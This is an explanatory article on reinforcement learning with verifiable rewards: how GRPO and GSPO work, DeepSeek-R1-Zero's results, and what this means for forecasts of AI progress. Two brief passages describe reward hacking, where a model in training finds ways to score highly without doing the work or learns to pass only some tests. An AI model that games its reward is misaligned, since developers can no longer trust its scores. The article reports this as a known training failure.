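# Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks and whether AI capability can grow without deployment

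## What is training on verifiable tasks, and why does it matter to forecasts of AI progress?

In reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, an AI model attempts problems, a program checks whether each attempt is correct, and training makes the behaviour that led to correct attempts more likely. Since late 2024, developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) have used it to improve their models' performance in mathematics, programming and science. It matters to forecasts because this training happens inside the laboratory, so if it can make models much more capable, their progress need not depend on releasing them to customers. People who expect AI to transform the economy within about a decade disagree with those who expect it to take several decades about how far this can go.

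### How a language model is built

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters, which developers set in stages.

The first stage is pretraining. The model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its DeepSeek-V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but only continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example: when a user types "The president of the united states in 2006 was", one strong base model answers George W. Bush, then continues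 with the governor of Florida, stray dates and web-page clutter. In discussions of reinforcement learning, "base model" means more generally whatever model the reinforcement learning starts from.

Post-training is all the training done after pretraining. It usually begins with instruction tuning, which uses the same next-token method on a much smaller set of questions paired with good answers, so the model learns by imitation to respond to requests. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe, the template for the first ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 such examples.

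In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, nobody has to show the model a good answer. The model produces a complete attempt, called a rollout, something scores it, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes its score from a reward model, a second model trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. That suits a request such as "explain opportunity cost", where clarity and completeness matter and no single answer is correct. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that marks an attempt right or wrong without a human.

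### Verifiers and environments

The simplest verifier is an answer key. Lambert gives the example "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The model writes out its working and puts its final answer in an agreed format, such as a box. A short program extracts the answer, compares it with 77, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The program does not check the working, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

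For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the model's code on inputs whose correct outputs are known. If the task is to write a function returning the nth Fibonacci number, the tests might call it with 0, 1 and 10 and expect 0, 1 and 55. Some developers give partial credit for passing some of the tests. Many different programs can pass them all, which is why Lambert and his collaborators dropped their original name for the method, "RL with Ground Truth rewards". A verifier can compare a solution to a stored reference answer, but it can also check the solution in other ways, as unit tests do.

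A proof checker goes further and checks the reasoning itself. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the program confirms that every step follows by fixed logical rules. Proofs in ordinary prose can't be checked as easily. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) left proofs out of its 26,000 mathematics training questions because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. Even with a formal proof, a person still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

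These programs can mark answers at a scale that no staff of human graders could match. In training a model called R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues had it attempt 32 questions at every step, 16 times each, for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. A person who spent one minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need some 44 years to mark them. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, and even that was modest here. Lambert puts the RL for DeepSeek's finished model, R1, at 147,000 hours of processor time, against 2.8 million for pretraining the model underneath it. But DeepSeek's team had made little use of large-scale RL on software engineering tasks, because the tests used to mark them took too long to run.

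Many useful tasks take a series of steps rather than a single answer, so developers also build environments, which are resettable settings, such as a simulated website or a code repository, where a model can act and receive a score. DeepSeek's training data included a related set of 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and report bugs. Each problem consisted of a bug report, the buggy code and a set of tests that the code failed. A program can restore such a repository to its starting state as often as training requires, which is not possible with a hospital or a sales department.

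Guo and colleagues, who made training on verifiable tasks famous, saw great promise in the method for "any task that can be effectively evaluated by a verifier", but warned that progress might stall on tasks such as writing, where a reliable score is hard to construct. They did not use reward models for their reasoning tasks because a model in training tends to find ways to get high scores from the reward model without doing the work, a failure known as reward hacking.

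### How the method became public

Updating a system according to whether it got the answer right is close to the textbook definition of RL, and researchers were applying versions of this idea to language models by 2022. More recent work differs in scale, and probably also in the skill of the models it starts from. Lambert points to several indications that RL for reasoning became workable only with the leading models of about 2024 onwards, which suggests that a base model needs a certain level of skill before this kind of training works well.

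OpenAI brought the approach to wide attention on 12 September 2024 with its o1 model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) described large-scale RL on the model's "chain of thought", the text it generates while working towards an answer. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average with a single attempt at each, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI also reported that performance kept rising with more RL and with more time spent on each answer, and that the constraints on scaling this approach differed substantially from those on pretraining. The last point was perhaps the important one for forecasters, because it suggested a second way to increase capability with more computing power. OpenAI has since retired the preview version of o1 from its API and marked o1 itself as deprecated.

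Two months later, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the final stage of an openly documented training recipe, after instruction tuning and preference tuning. The model earned a reward only when a program had verified its answer. The run used only around 10,000 prompts and trained skills with checkable answers, such as mathematics and following precise instructions.

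In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 with its weights (the trained parameters) and a detailed account of the training. For a related experimental model, R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped instruction tuning and applied rule-based rewards directly to the base model, which produced large gains in mathematics and code. Other developers followed quickly. Lambert lists more than two dozen notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025, and writes that RL has gone from a finishing touch to a "load-bearing component" of the training of leading models.

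### The dispute over forecasts

Deployment is the use of a model by people or firms outside the laboratory that trained it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy, including the changes in organisations and rules that it requires. Capability can grow quickly while diffusion is slow, since a model can become far better at mathematics in a year when few firms change how they work. The disagreement about verifiable tasks is over whether growth in capability depends on deployment.

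Short-timeline forecasters think AI capability can grow largely without deployment. The best-known statement of their view is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors in which a research laboratory develops superhuman AI in relative isolation. They expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI systems automate AI research. Later in 2025, members of both camps co-wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which three short-timeline forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary from the same year, suggests that proponents of fast timelines might argue from how AI systems are trained. Some sophisticated skills, above all coding, are well suited to development in the lab,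 and a system that became extremely good at them might acquire general abilities that help it progress elsewhere without much outside feedback. The encouraging precedent is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed every human chess player after a few hours of games against itself.

Normal-technology proponents think that the most consequential abilities will have to come from use in the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, also published in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University compare AI to electricity and the internet. They describe a progression from invention to products, adoption and diffusion, in which the earlier stages advance through what people learn in the later ones. They contrast AlphaZero with self-driving cars, which improved through a similar loop of practice and better data but took more than two decades because the practice had to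 happen on roads. In the joint essay with the *AI 2027* team, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that nobody will develop strong AGI in the lab, and that building it will require a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace. They are more cautious in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), where they write that certain capabilities "might" require real-world interaction and concede that they could be wrong about the limits on AI systems improving AI.

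### Three meanings of "without deployment"

"Without deployment" has at least three senses, so both sides can agree that a model improved without deployment and still mean different things. Evidence that a model improved in one sense is often poor evidence that it improved in another.

The weakest sense of growth without deployment is growth before release, meaning that the developer has not released the trained model. This is true of every model between the end of training and its launch, so on its own it shows little about where the ability came from. It does affect what a laboratory can do next, because staff can use an unreleased model in their own research, and such internal use does not count as deployment.

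Growth without deployment can also mean growth without a user signal, meaning that no user supplies the score used in training. An answer key or a proof checker meets this condition. So does a panel of paid raters, because they work for the developer and are not its customers. A score built from customers' approval clicks does not meet it. This sense concerns only the score, not where the tasks came from or what the base model had already learned.

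In the most demanding sense, growth without deployment means growth independent of earlier releases, where the gain does not depend on any AI model that people outside the laboratory have used. A gain can depend on an earlier release through data, as when a released chatbot's outputs end up in the next model's training text. It can also depend on one through failures. Suppose customers find a coding assistant deleting files it should have kept, and the developer responds by building a thousand practice tasks that test for that mistake. A program marks every attempt and no user supplies a score, but the developer would not have known to build the tasks if it had not released the product.

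R1-Zero's gains came without deployment in two senses, because the model was unreleased until January 2025 and its rewards came entirely from rules, with no signal from users. But the gains may have depended on the release of OpenAI's models. The RL started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and Guo and colleagues report that some web pages in that model's pretraining text contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, which people had posted online. DeepSeek's team says that it did not include such text intentionally, and that the base model "may" have acquired knowledge from other models indirectly. How much this helped is uncertain. Guo and colleagues credit the mathematics and code in the pretraining text with enabling the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which RL could pick out the good ones, so the OpenAI-generated answers may have contributed to the ability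 that RL strengthened. The finished R1 also relied on users more directly, since some of the prompts for its reward model came from people who had agreed to share their data.

Strict independence from earlier releases is therefore rare, and any model pretrained on recent web text probably lacks it. But this dependence slows future progress only if it recurs. Chatbot answers that were already on the web in 2024 are available to every later training run, so a developer can draw on them for years without releasing anything. If developers instead have to release each new generation of models before they can learn what to fix, the pace of release limits how fast capability can grow.

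## How does a right-or-wrong signal improve a model?

A verifier's mark shows only whether an answer was right, not where a failed derivation went wrong or what method would work better. Reinforcement learning uses these marks to compare several attempts by the model at the same problem. When some attempts succeed and others fail, training makes text like the successes more probable and text like the failures less probable. The successes have to come from the model itself, which explains much of what a laboratory can and cannot teach with this method.

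### One training step

Researchers call the model under training a policy and write it as $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all of its parameters. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, define the aim of RLVR as finding the parameters that maximise the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\right]\right]$$

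Here $x$ is a problem from the training set $D$, and $y$ is one of the model's rollouts on that problem. The reward $r$ is 1 if the verifier accepts the final answer and 0 if it doesn't. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The inner average is over the model's possible rollouts on a problem, weighted by their probability, and the outer one is over the problems. Because $r$ is always 0 or 1, $J(\theta)$ is the expected share of training problems the model gets right with one attempt at each.

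Nobody can calculate that average exactly, because the number of possible rollouts is astronomical, so training estimates it from samples. DeepSeek did this for R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that Shao and colleagues had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and that many open projects have since adopted. The training program draws a problem and has the model generate a group of $G$ rollouts, $y_1$ to $y_G$. The rollouts differ because the model picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has predicted. The verifier marks every rollout, and the program converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage $A_i$, which measures how much better or worse that rollout did than its group:

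$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \delta}$$

In this formula $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards (a measure of how spread out they are), and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero when all the rewards are equal. The program then adjusts the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

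The term $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the whole rollout, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ points in the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and an advantage of larger magnitude moves them further. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage.

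Suppose the group has eight rollouts and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58. The update therefore raises the probability of every token in the two correct rollouts and lowers, about a third as strongly, the probability of every token in the six wrong ones. The same calculation for other groups of eight gives:

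| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none wrong |

A rare success gets a strong push, and so does a rare failure on a problem that the model usually solves.

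The update is crude because it treats every part of a rollout alike. If the model makes an error halfway through, notices it and still reaches the right answer, training reinforces the error along with the recovery. The method still works because it averages over a very large number of rollouts. Sound steps appear more often in correct rollouts than in wrong ones, so the updates that reinforce them add up, while updates to irrelevant text tend to cancel out.

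Developers usually add safeguards against changing the model too much at once, partly because the outputs it learns from are often slightly out of date. In training R1-Zero, DeepSeek's team generated 8,192 outputs at a time and then made 16 updates from them, so by the last update the model differed slightly from the one that had produced the outputs. GRPO corrects for this with a ratio, the probability that the current model gives a token divided by the probability that the older model gave it. It also clips this ratio, so once it leaves a set band, pushing the token's probability further in the same direction brings no additional gain. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, for R1, a narrow band cut off the learning signal for many tokens, while a wide one risked instability. A second safeguard, the KL penalty, discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek's team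 replaced this copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

GRPO's main attraction is that it needs less computation than the older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second model, called a value model and usually about as large as the first, to predict how well a rollout will turn out, and uses that prediction as the baseline for comparison. DeepSeek's team also found this prediction inherently difficult in long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on, so a half-finished rollout is a poor guide to the final mark. GRPO uses the group's average as the baseline, which requires more rollouts per problem. Lambert notes that developers often run it with far more rollouts per prompt than other methods, because a rollout's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group. GRPO reduces computation more than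 it improves quality. In DeepSeek's comparison on competition mathematics, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when run with PPO's usual settings, and nearly as well after careful tuning.

### When every attempt fails

If all eight rollouts are wrong, every reward is 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a zero-advantage group and shows that its rewards contribute nothing to the update. This is true whether the attempts were all one arithmetic slip away from the answer or were gibberish. A group in which every rollout succeeds also has zero advantages, but in that case the model had little left to learn.

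Training on such a group can still change the model without teaching it anything about the problem. The KL penalty can pull the model back towards its reference copy. R1-Zero was also rewarded for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags, and this counted as much as accuracy, so a group of wrong answers could still have taught it where to put the tags.

How often a problem produces a useful group depends on how likely the model is to solve it. If it succeeds on a fraction $p$ of attempts, the chance that a group of $G$ contains at least one success is $1 - (1-p)^G$. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight contains a success about 8% of the time. At 0.1% the figure is under 1%, so about 125 groups, or a thousand attempts, go by for each one from which the model can learn. Larger groups help, but they cost proportionally more:

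| Success rate per attempt | Group of 8 | Group of 16 (R1-Zero) | Group of 64 (DeepSeekMath) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |

This is why the starting model must already be good. DeepSeek's team first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which consistently failed to improve on the AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves instead of reasoning better. The team saw substantial gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more, and concluded that the method depends heavily on the starting model's capacity.

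Size is probably only part of the explanation, though. DeepSeek's team later ran about 10,000 updates on Qwen2-Math-7B, an equally small model specialised in mathematics. It reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 exam, against 7.9% and 4.6% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. RL seems to depend on the model already solving some of the training problems some of the time, which either general capacity or prior training in the subject can make possible. Yue and colleagues describe a similar constraint in other fields. Open projects on code and on reasoning about images typically start RL from instruction-tuned models, because training from a base model has proved unstable and not very effective.

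The difficulty of the tasks has to match the model for the same reason. Cai and colleagues measure difficulty separately for each model by letting it attempt each problem up to 256 times and recording when it first succeeds. Problems it solves on the first attempt are "easy", those that take 2 to 8 attempts are "medium", 9 to 32 "hard" and 33 to 256 "frontier", and those it never solves are "beyond". A frontier problem has a success rate of very roughly 0.4% to 3%, so a group of eight attempts will contain a success roughly 3% to 22% of the time.

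They then choose training problems from these bands. If the model can solve many problems occasionally but not reliably, they drop the easy ones. If most problems are beyond it, they have to keep the easier bands, because training on only the hardest problems would produce largely zero-advantage groups. As the model improves, they measure again and move the range upwards. For problems just out of reach, they also fine-tune the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 selected problems per round before resuming RL. Researchers dispute whether RL on its own can give a model abilities that it lacked entirely, but it struggles to do so because it needs at least one success to reinforce.

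As a model improves, it can learn from problems that were previously too hard for it. If training on easier mathematics raises the success rate on a harder problem from 0.1% to 10%, the chance that a group of eight attempts is useful for training rises from under 1% to 57%. A laboratory can repeat this without customers, as long as it has problems at each level of difficulty and the skill learned at one level carries over to the next.

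### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known open demonstration of the method is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek's team skipped instruction tuning because they suspected that imitating human solutions might limit what the model would try, partly because written solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking behind them. They prompted the model to think before answering, without specifying how. During training, its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised the final score to 86.7%.

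The starting model's success rate was already well within the range where the signal is useful. If it solved a problem 15.6% of the time, about 93% of groups of 16 attempts would include at least one success. On MATH, a standard collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, its accuracy at the hardest level rose from about 55% early in training to about 90%. Accuracy at the easiest three levels quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there.

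The model's answers also became longer during training, without any reward for length. DeepSeek's researchers counted words associated with second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found them five to seven times as frequent as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The team presents this as reasoning that the model developed by itself. GRPO could have produced it without any rule rewarding the word "wait". If rollouts in which the model stopped to check its work ended in correct answers more often, training would have reinforced the checking along with everything else in them.

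However, the researchers also changed the training conditions at about step 8,200, when they doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. They report that both accuracy and answer length jumped at that point. The use of "wait" jumped at nearly the same time, so the longer limit may be part of the reason. The base model may also have learned to check and backtrack from its pretraining text, which included a good deal of worked reasoning. The experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B was meant to address this objection. That model came out in August 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and it still improved. The evidence is fairly strong that RL greatly increases checking and backtracking, but weaker that RL introduced them.

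Some of the gain could also come from test questions that leaked into the pretraining data. DeepSeek's team removed text that overlapped with those questions, but acknowledges that its filter could not catch paraphrases. Leaked questions can't explain most of the gain, though, because the finished R1, which had further training, solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, an exam set after its training.

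R1-Zero's verifier didn't check readability, and the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. For R1, the team first fine-tuned the model on thousands of readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language, though that reward slightly reduced performance.

Training R1-Zero took 512 processors about 198 hours, or 101,000 processor-hours. DeepSeek estimates the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of two dollars per processor-hour and excluding the cost of the base model. That works out to roughly 68 seconds of processor time and four cents for each of about 5.3 million marked attempts.

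### What open recipes do differently in 2026

Published training methods still follow the same outline in 2026, and some projects use GRPO almost unchanged. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, applies it to mathematical reasoning with tools and omits the KL penalty. The larger changes have come with longer rollouts, in which a model acts as an agent, calling tools and responding to the results over many steps.

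GRPO's ratios become a problem in this setting. It calculates one for every token, and over thousands of tokens a few extreme values can make the updates erratic. The difficulty is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, because a small change in the parameters can alter which sub-networks a token passes through. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), from the team behind the Qwen models, proposed a variant known as GSPO, which replaces the many ratios with a single one for the whole rollout:

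$$s = \left(\rho_1 \, \rho_2 \cdots \rho_T\right)^{1/T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the rollout and $\rho_t$ is the ratio for token $t$, so $s$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in a thousand becomes three times as probable and the rest don't change, GRPO uses a ratio of 3 at that token, while GSPO uses a ratio of about 1.001 for the whole rollout. GSPO also clips whole rollouts instead of single tokens. The Qwen team reports more stable and efficient training than with GRPO and credits GSPO with part of the improvement in its Qwen3 models. *ACLArena* (2026), which trains agents on a sequence of different tasks, uses GSPO throughout for its stability on long rollouts.

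It is less certain why GSPO works. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes a test on a mixture-of-experts model that kept the clipping of whole rollouts but removed the weighting by the new ratio. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that the clipping accounts for most of GSPO's benefit. The test covered only one model and one set of mathematics problems, so it doesn't settle the question.

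GSPO also still assigns credit crudely. A rollout in which the model searched well, misread one document and then reasoned correctly from the misreading gets one mark and one ratio. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) and *HISPO* (2026) both identify this as the method's weakness and propose ways to treat parts of a rollout differently. *Glasseek* (2026), an open recipe for agents that answer questions by searching, builds on GSPO and describes a token-level version for when different parts of a rollout deserve different advantages. That version is numerically identical to ordinary GSPO when every token has the same advantage, so it helps only when there is a finer score than one mark per rollout.

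Partial credit is one source of finer scores. Shao and colleagues tried it with GRPO in 2024, using a reward model to score each step of a solution, so that a token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and the steps after it. DeepSeek's team abandoned step-by-step scoring when training R1 because they found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and expected reward hacking. Recent work on agents has returned to partial credit in other forms. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) uses GSPO with a reward made up of separate components to train agents to review scientific papers and answer reviews, tasks that involve repeated tool use and checking citations.

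Partial credit can let a model learn from a zero-advantage group, but it changes what the model learns. Suppose eight attempts at a programming task all fail, and one of them passes three of the five tests while the others pass none. If the whole task gets a single mark, the model learns nothing from the group. If each test earns a point, the best attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. A complete success would get the same advantage if it were the only one in the group, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between partial and full success. This helps a lot if the partly successful approach leads towards a full solution. But if there is an easy way to pass three tests that can never pass the other two, training will push the model towards it.

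### One mark after hours of work

Longer tasks yield less signal for the same amount of computing, even with these improvements, because the verifier still gives about one mark per attempt. R1-Zero's training produced one mark for every 68 seconds of processor time, or about 5.3 million marks in 101,000 processor-hours. If each attempt had taken four processor-hours, the same computing would have produced about 25,000 marks, enough for fewer than 1,600 groups of 16.

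Success also tends to become rarer as tasks get longer. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and any error is fatal, it completes a 50-step task on 36% of attempts and a 200-step task on less than 2%. Almost every group of eight attempts contains a success on the shorter task, but only about 13% of groups do on the longer one, and each of those attempts takes about four times as much computation. A model that can notice and repair its errors would succeed more often than this, which is one reason the self-correction that appeared in R1-Zero matters beyond mathematics.

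The right-or-wrong signal is also harder to use on long tasks. When an attempt fails after 200 steps, the update lowers the probability of all 200, although perhaps only one was a mistake. Training can still separate good steps from bad ones by averaging over many attempts, but longer tasks require more attempts while allowing fewer of them.

Checking can be slow too. DeepSeek's team ran its verifiers in parallel with the generation of new attempts to reduce waiting, but slow software engineering tests still held back that part of the training. As a result, R1 improved less in software engineering than in math. It solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, against 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the instruction-tuned model built on the same base. On the 2024 AIME, a math competition, R1 scored 79.8% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2%. The team expected engineering performance to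 improve with more software engineering training data and tests that didn't hold up the rest of the training.

Some of these costs will fall as models improve. A better starting model fails less often, and developers can begin with short tasks and lengthen them as success rates rise. They can also give partial credit where someone can define intermediate results worth rewarding. Computing budgets can grow too, so these costs don't set a fixed limit on how long a task a laboratory can train on. But a year-long project still costs far more to practise than a mathematics problem, even if both end in a perfectly reliable check.

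Deployment doesn't remove this difficulty by itself. A customer's verdict on a month of work by an AI agent also arrives late, and it is usually less clear than a unit test result. But deployment can change who pays for the attempts, since customers cover the computing costs of work they wanted done anyway. This advantage grows with the length of the task.

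## How much of the recent growth in capability comes from this training?

Training on verifiable tasks probably accounts for a large part of the growth in AI capability in mathematics and programming since late 2024, but nobody outside the leading laboratories can say precisely how much. Progress on several broad measures sped up around the time developers began this training at scale. But in the same months they also let their models reason for much longer and used more computing power on each answer, so the timing alone doesn't show which change contributed most.

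### The speed-up since 2024

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, tests whether progress has sped up. It fits eight kinds of curve to past results on four measures of capability and checks which curve best predicts results left out of the fit.

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Another is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Epoch AI built the remaining two indices for the study. One combines mathematics benchmarks, including mock AIME exams and FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems. The other uses WeirdML V2, in which a model has five attempts to write working machine-learning code without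 outside tools.

Questions differ in difficulty, so Epoch AI built the last two indices with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It assigns each AI model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each question $j$ a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. For the mathematics questions, the predicted chance of a correct answer is

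$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty should succeed half the time. If its ability is 2 higher and the discrimination is 1, it should succeed 88% of the time. Epoch AI then rescaled the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, as they do on the ECI.

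The eight curves range from steady progress to an explosion:

| Curve | Formula for the score $y$ at time $t$ | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models start at a different level and improve at a different rate |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one bend | Progress may change pace once, at a date the fit selects |
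| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | The pace keeps rising, by an amount that depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | The score becomes infinite at a finite date |

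A flexible curve can fit almost any past record, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to data up to June 2024, compared the forecast with what came later, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Its main criterion was the forecast error over the six months after each cut-off. It also checked whether dropping a single observation, or a tenth of the data, would change which curve did best. It prepared the data in four ways, one of which prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

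For the ECI, the METR time horizon and the mathematics index, the evidence for a speed-up was strong under all four preparations. The best predictor across these measures was the pair of lines, in which reasoning models began with a jump above the older trend and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate. Epoch AI separated the two groups of models knowing that reasoning models had turned out to be important, which may make the pair of lines look like a slightly better predictor than it is.

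WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single trend line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their RL on such a constrained setting. If so, the result fits the idea that gains appear where developers train for them. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change of pace.

Epoch AI also warns against reading the speed-up as general. The three measures that accelerated mostly test mathematics and programming, which developers have deliberately targeted and where a program can easily check the answer. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

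### Separating training from thinking time

In an update with data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year before them. If the older trend had continued after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score would have risen from about 133 to about 144 by June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month. By this rough estimate, the older trend accounts for about 11 of the roughly 30 points gained, and whatever changed in late 2024 accounts for the remaining 60% or so.

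RL's own share could be higher or lower than 60%. It would be higher if the older trend would have flattened without reasoning models, and lower if developers would otherwise have put the same effort into pretraining. Epoch AI also counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so gains from anything else that improved from then on, such as data or computing budgets, are counted together with RL's.

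Pairs of closely related models give a cleaner comparison. Epoch AI's table includes several developers' models in two versions, one of them trained to reason at length:

| Ordinary version | ECI | Reasoning version | ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 | 5.7 |
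| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 146.1 | 5.5 |

In each pair, the gap is roughly a year of progress at the older rate. DeepSeek's pair is the most informative because both models were trained from the same base model, so better pretraining can't explain the difference. But R1 also writes much longer answers than V3, and part of its higher score comes from the extra thinking.

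In the November 2025 paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the two effects by plotting benchmark scores against the number of tokens a model used per answer. On a logarithmic token scale, the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, rose along a straight line. The earlier model from which Anthropic probably built it scored only slightly below that line, so the training had helped a little at equal length. It helped much more by enabling the model to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

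Ord concludes that most of the gain came from longer thinking, but dividing the credit this way is partly arbitrary because the gain depended on both the training and the thinking time. The earlier model would not have gained as much from 30 times the tokens, because it had not learned to use them. The division still matters for cost, since a developer pays for training once but pays for the computing behind long answers, called inference, every time someone uses the model.

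### Ord's estimate of the returns to RL

Ord's more important claim concerns what happens as developers spend more on RL. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. One shows the model's AIME score rising with the computing used for RL, and the other shows it rising with the computing used per answer. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover about a hundredfold increase, so equal distances represent equal multiples. The points lie on roughly straight lines, which means that the score $S$ follows

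$$S = c + m\log_{10} C$$

where $C$ is the amount of computing, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is the number of percentage points gained for each tenfold increase. A hundredfold rise in inference took the score from about 20% to about 80%, so $m$ is about 30. A hundredfold rise in RL took it only from about 33% to about 66%, so $m$ is about half as large.

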